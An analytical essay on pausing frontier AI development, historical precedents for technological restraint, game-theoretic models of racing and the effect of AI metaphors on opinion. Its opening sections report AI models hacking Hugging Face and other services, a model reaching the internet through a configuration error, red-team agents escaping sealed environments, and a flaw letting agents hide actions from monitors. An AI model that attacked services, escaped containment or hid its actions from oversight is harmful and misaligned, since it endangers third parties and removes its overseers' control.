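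Companies can also stop training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July attack, in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. This pause covered only some kinds of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it applied to reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deployment, and that the largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on 28 August. The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

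| What the company stopped | How long | What continued | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, after the July attack | Two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Resumed |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Product launches, apparently including two other GPT-6 models | Resumed, without internet access |
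| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra released |
| Anthropic: training of its next model and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks, to January | Sale of existing models | Still paused |

OpenAI used the September pause to set teams of AI agents on its own defences. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI found no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI now intends to train its frontier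 models offline until it has adequate safeguards.

Outsiders could not easily follow any of this. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not describe the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the groups had not verified the repairs.

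Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability over the summer and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Even a six-week delay could matter if, as the company argues in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

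These pauses weaken the claim that nobody can stop. They were expensive, and OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", but both companies survived them. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of its announcement, although we cannot judge the cost of a longer pause from one morning's trading. Firms say that rivals would overtake them if they stopped alone for long, and AFP reports that the coordinated international slowdown Anthropic suggested has not happened.

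In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announces his company's delay, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He means the whole field, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose. This is also a good objection to the myth of Pandora's jar, because Zeus had chosen the jar's contents before Pandora touched it. But it makes Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible harder to defend, since whether a slowdown is feasible depends partly on what the leading companies choose.

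### Genes, clones and bombs

In November 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues published a practical way to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made this approach into rules.

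The method for making recombinant DNA was already in print, so the biologists did not take it back. They held off using it for about seven months, which was possible because few laboratories could do the work, many depended on the same funder, and there was not yet much money in it. Once there was, compliance with the rules weakened. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

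The restraint on human reproductive cloning has held for longer. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries passed bans, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Weak demand probably explains more of this than the bans do. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, few parents would accept such odds, and most people who want children have other ways to have them. The same technique has spread where there is demand, and companies will clone a dead pet for tens of thousands of dollars. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken the related taboo on editing the genes of babies. The children had already been born when a court sent him to prison.

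Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because many governments wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The general principles are in textbooks, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, costly and hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment, and inspectors can measure the material. South Africa even dismantled its six weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

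Nuclear technology has leaked out of this system several times. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs that an engineer had taken from the Netherlands. Designs spread more easily than uranium. Similarly, a thief can copy a finished AI model's weights far more easily than he can build the data centre that trained it.

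| Case | Who can do it | Can outsiders see it? | Demand | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | A small community of laboratories | Partly, through funders and publications | Mostly scientific at first | Little during the pause; a breach of the rules in 1977 |
| Human cloning | Skilled laboratories with egg donors and surrogates | A living child would be hard to hide for ever | Weak | Nothing proven |
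| Nuclear weapons | States with enriched uranium or plutonium | Often; the plants are large | Strong in some states | Designs, equipment, a few new nuclear powers |
| Training frontier models | A few companies with huge numbers of chips | The buildings, but not what runs inside | Very strong | Ideas, staff, possibly weights |
| Running published weights | Anyone with suitable machines | Hardly | Strong | Everything, by design |

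### What is still in the jar

The history suggests treating AI as many jars rather than one. Published weights and research are already out, and rules for them have to work like public health, by detecting harm, repairing what is vulnerable and holding people responsible. A model that exists only on its owner's computers is still inside its jar, and so is one that nobody has trained yet. Saying "the box is open" about AI in general treats these models as if they had already been released.

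Whether a closed jar stays closed depends on security. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei thinks this is typical of the industry. The company has built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. A single theft could permanently move a model into the first group, and so could the model copying itself out.

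Training the most advanced AI models shares some features that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and satellites can photograph the data centres. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to records or machines. Demand for AI is also far stronger than demand for cloned babies. And the computing needed for a given level of ability has kept falling, so limits on the largest training runs would delay a capability but not prevent it permanently.

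Delay is still useful if people know what they are waiting for. Berg and his colleagues explained publicly why they had stopped, and they called the meeting that decided how to restart. Anthropic has named January as the time to judge its own progress, which leaves the decision to the company. Under the law that Amodei proposes, the developer would no longer decide alone, because regulators could block a commercial release or an internal training run when they judged the risk unacceptable.

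## Is the danger pride or competitive pressure?

Amodei is asking for a law that could overrule him. Whether that is the right remedy depends on why companies build systems that their own leaders call dangerous. Moralists who cite the old stories tend to blame the builders' pride and argue that the public needs humbler builders or someone who can say no to the current ones. Others blame competition. If a company that held back would lose to one that didn't, a humbler chief executive would change very little.

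### The case for pride

Hubris is overreaching pride, and in the Greek sources the word covers conduct that violates the limits set for mortals. Sherwin illustrates it with a line from the philosopher Heraclitus (around 500 BCE), who wrote that the sun will not overstep his measures, and that if he does, the Erinyes (the Furies) will find him out. Sherwin believes that the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI share a vision of an all-powerful AI god that will soon deliver people to a utopia, though he suspects the vision may be a pretext for a rush to wealth and power. He argues that a culture that welcomes AI as a godsend makes its dangers more likely, and that a culture is more likely to produce some check on arrogance if it objects to it and answers it with a story about social cooperation.

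The line from Heraclitus supports a slightly different point, since the sun keeps to his path because the Furies would come after him if he strayed, not out of modesty. Sherwin's own proposals for monitoring and binding standards also rely more on enforcement than on a change of heart. The accords against the spread of nuclear weapons, his main historical example, probably came at least as much from governments' fear of one another as from humility.

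Schneier and Raghavan also say that the genie stories warn of hubris, but they stretch the word to mean the belief that you can control the world by describing what you want and leaving powerful forces to do what you meant. They find this belief in alchemists and in generals who mistook a map for the terrain. By that definition, the modest Mr White's wish is hubris too, and so are most instructions people give.

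In 1964 Wiener gave a more exact description of the type he called the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or organiser of engineers who seeks power and has no patience with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable. Such a man chooses meek subordinates and is delighted to learn that a machine can replace them. Wiener had met these people mostly under free enterprise but thought they existed under communism too.

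Wiener thought that the gadget worshiper, in wishing to shift responsibility, resembles shipwrecked castaways who draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, and officers who load some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks. He expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to salve his conscience in the same way. This is an odd sort of pride, because the gadget worshiper wants to avoid the personal responsibility that Faustus accepts by signing his contract in blood. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, makes a similar argument with Talos and the golem, artificial guardians to whom people delegated authority. He holds that the ethical risk in AI comes from people shedding responsibility, and he includes institutional incentives among the causes.

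The accusation of pride is strongest against developers who trust themselves with a technology they call dangerous. Amodei has promised to stop if he no longer believes that people can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he expects that he would notice if it were false and then stop. That seems a fair complaint, because the people best placed to discover that Anthropic can't build AI safely are also among those with the most to lose from discovering it.

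### Lazy, greedy and unlucky

Few of these stories are about pride, although people often draw that moral from them. It fits Faust and the Prometheus who defies Zeus on stage, but not the greedy Midas or the unlucky fisherman. Wiener even has some sympathy for the apprentice whose laziness causes a flood. He compares the apprentice with a boy who tended one of Thomas Newcomen's early steam engines and had to pull a string to work the valve. The boy, also lazy, tied the string to a moving part so that the engine pulled it for him, which led engineers to a useful invention, the automatic valve gear.

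People who say that the myths teach us to beware of hubris are drawing on only some of them. An inspector who follows their advice and watches for boasting will miss the danger from people who are tired, frightened or busy.

The older Greek sense of hubris may survive this objection better than the modern one. If hubris is conduct that crosses a limit, a company can be guilty of it without employing a single arrogant person. Heraclitus wrote that the Furies would find the sun out if it overstepped its measures, and he did not mention its motives.

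### The slope and the avalanche

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that later investigations showed the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but the engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

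The engineers in this account were under structural pressure rather than drunk on power. Structural pressure means incentives that push people towards a risky choice whatever their character. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that people who sort AI's dangers into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, and so think of remedies such as training the engineer or punishing the person who misused the system. They argue that in many situations the risk would be about the same even if one person behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

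This is too strong as a description of the Uber crash, because the operator had been looking at her phone, and either she or the engineers could have saved the woman who was killed. It is more convincing for a thousand such cars run by a dozen competing companies, where a careful engineer at one company does not change what the others do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply it to states. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage, and a general on the other side could truthfully say the same.

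The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave this kind of trap its best-known name in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice children, and Alexander took him from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everybody runs one, everybody earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and once they all have, everybody earns nothing again. A farmer who then turns his filter back on loses $299 a month and hardly improves the lake.

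Alexander blamed competition, but his remedy was a Promethean plan rather than humility and cooperation. He thought competition would eventually strip away everything people value unless somebody built a superintelligent AI that shared human values and could act as a gardener for the whole universe. He expected readers to call this hubris, and replied that he didn't have "enough hubris not to try to kill God". By God he meant blind forces, and he thought it arrogant to expect mercy from them. Sherwin would presumably see the gardener as exactly the AI god that worries him.

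### Two firms

A simple model of two firms shows how competitive pressure affects their decisions and where character still matters. Each firm decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race ahead with a risky system or wait until it can make the system safe. The numbers stand for how well each firm does.

| | Both wait | Both race | One races, the other waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
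| Trust game | 3 each | 1 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm whose rival waits gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had waited. This result doesn't depend on pride, since two modest chief executives who want their firms to do well will also race.

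Concern for a rival can give a firm a reason to wait, even though modesty does not. If each firm values its rival's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own, waiting alongside a rival that waits is worth 3 + 3*w*, and racing past it is worth 4, so waiting is better once *w* is above one third. If the rival races, waiting is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, which gives the same threshold. Few firms care a third as much about a competitor's fortunes as about their own. But this calculation leaves out the public, and an executive who included it might well find a reason to wait.

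In the trust game, a firm that races alone gets 2. If its rival waits, a firm now does better by waiting too, with 3 against 2, but if its rival races, it still does better by racing. Both waiting and both racing are stable because neither firm gains by switching on its own. If *p* is the probability that the rival will wait, the expected payoff is 3*p* from waiting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so a firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. If racing alone were worth 2.9, the firm would need to be about 91% sure that its rival would wait.

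*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on games like these, classifies races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, the usual name for the trust game.

One leader's pride is enough to create competitive pressure, because it distorts his view of the payoffs. If he overrates his chance of building the system safely, he will think that racing alone is worth 4 when it is really worth 2, and he will race whatever he expects his rival to do. The rival may see the true payoffs, but her best reply to a racer is to race. She can truthfully say that competition forced her, and an outsider who interviewed only her would conclude that pride had nothing to do with it.

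### What a shared disaster changes

The prize for racing alone might shrink because racing can end in a disaster that ruins the winner too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this for two states that could each develop superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, how far ahead one of them is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how uncertain everyone is that superintelligence can be built.

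When the feared harm is low, both states race, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When it is very high, both pause without needing an agreement. Between these extremes, there is one range where a joint pause is stable if each state trusts the other, and another where the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Closely matched states are the most tempted to cut corners, and a bigger prize for the winner narrows the conditions for a pause. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Firms are better placed than states to avoid a race because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, a legislature or court can bind every company in a country, but no authority stands over governments in the same way.

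In the gloomier rival model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the expected damage from a disaster makes no difference to when a player goes ahead. The paper compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Here *D* is the damage from failure, *I* is the cost of acting, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If *I* is 1 and π is one half, the prize must exceed 12 when the damage is 10, and 102 when the damage is 100. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, though, waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so the expected damage is the same for both choices and cancels out.

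That conclusion depends on the assumption that waiting prevents nothing. If each of two systems independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the risk would be 19% with both running and 10% with one, so a firm that waited would remove nearly half the risk. The assumption is closer to the truth when a rival will soon build much the same system anyway. Much of the argument in 2026 was over whether rivals really would do so.

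### What the companies did

Anthropic should be a good test, because several of its founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the policy rules out waiting alone while a close rival races. Someone who suspects pride could answer that a humbler company would not have made a promise it might be unable to keep.

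In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that eventually gathered at least 1,171 signatures. It warned that automated AI research could advance the technology beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It said that intense competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down on its own, and that the world lacks the tools for slowing down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

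The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They hold some of the most powerful positions in the race, yet they were saying that it constrained them. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This makes sense in the trust game, where a firm needs to know that its rivals would also prefer to wait, but it would achieve little in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where racing is even more profitable if the rival waits.

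*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) described a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, whatever anyone else did. The second step, common limits on the pace of progress, required the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and probably the government's help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third required the cooperation of other governments, including authoritarian ones.

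*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". In Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path, though the details still needed work. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman added a day later that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. It also reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but did not want a handful of firms to control the frontier.

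The speed of the replies may be evidence of competitive pressure. Rivals who had feuded for years agreed within a day, as you would expect if each had wanted to slow down but been afraid to go first. But they gave up almost nothing by agreeing in public, and Musk had another reason to be friendly. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Altman's decision the same day to put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, citing safety, is better evidence because he gave something up.

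Karpf's simpler explanation for Amodei's essay is that Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to sell shares and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leader. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. This self-interest is neither hubris nor quite the pressure that Amodei complained of. It explains his essay better than it explains why competitors who were behind applauded.

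Governments were less willing. Within three days Donald Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", and he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to this remark, which puts the winner's advantage at its maximum and so leaves the least room for a pause. The newspaper also finds a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down while using controls on chip exports to keep China behind. In the model, this is the case where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, and a rival who sees it that way will not pause.

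Trust also depends on what people can check. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 test ban, which forbade nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where nobody could then detect them reliably from a distance. Amodei's evaluators are meant to make the companies' conduct visible, and he calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. By December, thezvi reported, the laboratories had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets, so competition had weakened a measure meant to relieve competitive pressure.

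Competition need not push companies towards carelessness. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He also admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In thezvi's view this is a poor trade, because Anthropic pulls its rivals into the race to build AI as well as the race to the top, and its idea of the top is still far too low.

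### Telling the two apart

If pride is the main cause, a company should become more careful when a cautious leader replaces a reckless one, and stay careful even as its competitors speed up. If pressure is the main cause, companies with very different founders should come to behave alike, and the same founder should behave differently as the company's competitive position changes.

On the whole, the events of 2026 point more to competitive pressure than to pride. A company founded by people worried about AI gave up the promise that most distinguished it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break out of tests that summer. Yeni Şafak reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was concerned that AI firms were putting competition before safety. Musk asked for regulation when he had no AI company and took a softer line once he had one, presumably more because his interests had changed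 than because his personality had.

The companies' similar behavior is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it looks, though. The people who run them have worked together, read the same essays and hired one another's staff. If Sherwin is right that they share a vision, they would behave alike even without competition. Competition may also fill the industry with confident people, because someone who doubts that his company can manage the danger is less likely to found it, or to stay at its head when investors want speed. Coxon's resignation had a similar effect at Anthropic, since it removed a worried employee.

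A better test would be whether companies behave differently without the pressure. If a company with a comfortable lead used it to go faster, that would count against competition as an excuse for hurrying. Anthropic's pause in November, when by Karpf's account it had been ahead, fits the policy it announced in February, but a six-week delay is only a small test.

Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and thezvi repeats the request. Someone driven only by competition should say yes, so a no would mean that he has other reasons for building AI and that the race is at most part of the explanation. Amodei rejected a halt to AI development in November partly because of AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. Both reasons would still apply if China and every American rival stopped. They may be good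 reasons, but a chief executive who holds them can't attribute his decision to build AI entirely to the race.

Competitive pressure can also become an excuse. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus, which explains its haste but does not excuse it. When people blame competitive pressure for their actions, it seems fair to ask whether they are trying to reduce it. By that measure, the July statement counts in its signatories' favour, while a company that praised pacing but lobbied against every rule could no longer use pressure as an excuse.

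### Stories with more than one person in them

Several writers have used these myths to describe systems, although critics sometimes suppose that a story can only blame a character, since it needs one. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels compared a whole society to the sorcerer, and the same pages explain why nobody in it can stop. The bourgeoisie, they wrote, cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production. A mill owner who is content with his old looms goes bankrupt, however humble he is. They also chose the sorcerer himself and not the apprentice, so their version has no master who might return and stop the spell.

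Goethe's Faust is about a hundred years old, and he has land on the shore, a workforce and little time left. Baucis, the old woman on the hill, says that human sacrifices bled for his canal and that people heard cries in the night. The critic Marshall Berman, in his 1982 book *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, called this Faust the Developer. He noticed that Faust wants Baucis and her husband gone but would rather not hear how it is done, and he saw in this a modern kind of evil that works through organisations and job titles. Pride also plays a part, because Faust complains that a few trees he doesn't own spoil his possession of the world. He orders the couple's removal out of pride, and his men burn down their house because they want to get the job finished.

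Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses a story with no proud character. It compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army is cutting down his forest. The danger comes from the difference in speed, as it did for Wiener. In Tolkien's book the trees eventually wake up and wreck the enemy's works in a fury, but an AI company probably doesn't want regulation like that.

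In his essay "Love Your Monsters", the French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not inventing it through a mixture of hubris and high technology. The creature says much the same in the novel, telling its maker that it was good until misery made it a fiend. Latour wanted people to care for their technologies as they would for their children. For AI, this would direct attention to what a company does after launch, such as watching for warnings and paying for repairs, which a firm in a race is tempted to neglect in favour of the next model. His reading helps less if the creature is dangerous however well its maker treats it, because then the decision to make it matters again.

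Frankenstein worked alone and in secret, with no competitors, so the novel is a fairly pure case of ambition without a race. Robert Walton has the same ambition, but his crew stop him. He is sailing for the North Pole when he takes the dying Frankenstein aboard. Ice traps the ship, and the crew ask Walton to promise that he will turn south if it gets free. Frankenstein urges them to be "more than men" and go on, but Walton reluctantly gives in to the crew because he cannot sail the ship without them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have some of the same power, though they used it to ask the government for better ways to slow AI development and did not refuse to work. They may soon lose that power, since their statement is about companies that believe they are close to automating the work these employees do.

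## Do the stories change what people believe and how AI models behave?

There is little evidence that retelling old stories to talk about AI changes what people believe. The evidence that stories change how AI models behave is better, because researchers can train the same model with some kinds of story added to or removed from its training data and compare the results.

### What people compare AI to

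Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Recruitment ran from May 2023 to August 2024 at about 1,000 people a month, with four months missed because of technical problems. After the researchers removed unusable answers, including some that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, 11,790 remained. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into twenty.

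Tools (such as calculators and Swiss Army knives) and brains were the most common answers, with 10% each. Search engines had 9%, and assistants and robots had 8% each. A group that includes genies, wizards and fortune-tellers came ninth, with 498 answers, or 4%. Another 78 answers named characters from folklore, such as fairy godmothers, Icarus and the devil. Prometheus, Faust and the sorcerer's apprentice were too rare to form their own groups.

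So only about one American in twenty chose anything like the stories common in essays on AI. Cheng and colleagues found that those who chose the genie mostly talked about its seemingly magical powers rather than a wish that goes wrong, though one person said that it can create good and bad things. The survey ended almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers may be different now.

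The metaphors people chose for AI were somewhat related to how much they trusted it. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness to adopt it. Adding the twenty metaphors raised these figures by three and two percentage points. Adding scores for how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound brought them to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. The genie was not among the strongest predictors.

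The scores are rough. Software calculated them from the wording and rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Cheng and colleagues also point out that their data cannot show causation. Someone who distrusts AI because it copied her drawings might call it a thief, and the word may add nothing to her distrust.

They still advise designers to avoid images such as the genie and the god, which may encourage people to rely on AI too much, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate. That was reasonable advice about the chatbots of 2024. It suits AI agents less well, because they can leave messages for one another, unlike a tool such as a calculator.

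### Beasts, viruses and brooms

A framing effect occurs when the way someone describes a matter changes people's judgement of it, though the facts stay the same. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiment on metaphor and framing, giving people a short report on crime in the invented city of Addison. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were identical. Roughly seven in ten readers of the beast version proposed more policing and punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read the virus version. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

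Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no reliable difference between the versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, which changed what some of the answers meant, and that the effect reappeared once they allowed for this. Both sides could have run their experiments properly and still got different results. If the true difference is five percentage points, an experiment with 250 readers in each group has a margin of error of about nine points, so it could easily find a difference of 14 points, or one of four points in the wrong direction. The effect seems most likely to be real but smaller than it first appeared, and sensitive to how researchers ask the question.

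Experiments that vary only the metaphor for an AI system are harder to find. In a 2020 experiment, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford told some people that a travel-planning chatbot was like a toddler and others that it was like a trained professional. A person typed the replies in both cases. People who had expected less of the chatbot rated it more highly afterwards. This suggests that a grand comparison can harm a product by raising expectations, which is relevant to companies that name their models after myths. The experiment didn't test whether a story changes what people want governments to do.

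Nobody seems to have tested this by having one group read about an AI accident compared to the apprentice's broom, another read the same facts with a comparison to a demon, and a third read only the facts. The crime studies suggest that readers of the demon version might ask for containment and punishment, and readers of the broom version for better instructions. This is a guess, and the difference might well be too small to detect without thousands of people.

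### Does doom crowd out the present?

Researchers have more thoroughly tested the related complaint that the dominant stories about AI distract the public from its present problems. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had this worry. One of them said that vivid thought experiments make a danger easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI change what people believe. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American, with 1,500 from Britain. Some read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a catastrophe. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

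In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 on the same scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

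Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the second, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which supports the critics. But this result fell just short of statistical significance after the adjustment, and the difference was gone in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so a single result like this is weak evidence.

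People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they read. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the average reader forget about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions only once, immediately after people read the headlines, so they don't show whether the change lasted a week or would persist after people read a competing headline. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about AI. The distraction that critics fear could also happen among ministers, editors and research funders, and a survey of the public would miss it.

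Raising someone's estimate of a danger doesn't necessarily get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and messages that don't relate to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical reason to get the answer right but also some attachment to their strategy. If they are right, "The Monkey's Paw", with its factory accident and its debt on the house, should move people more than Prometheus does.

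### The same plot in other languages

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew their pairs of hopes and fears mainly from English-language books and films. They later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), in which scholars from many countries describe how their own cultures picture intelligent machines. These essays show that the English-speaking repertoire of AI stories is not universal, but they don't measure how often a given plot occurs in each place.

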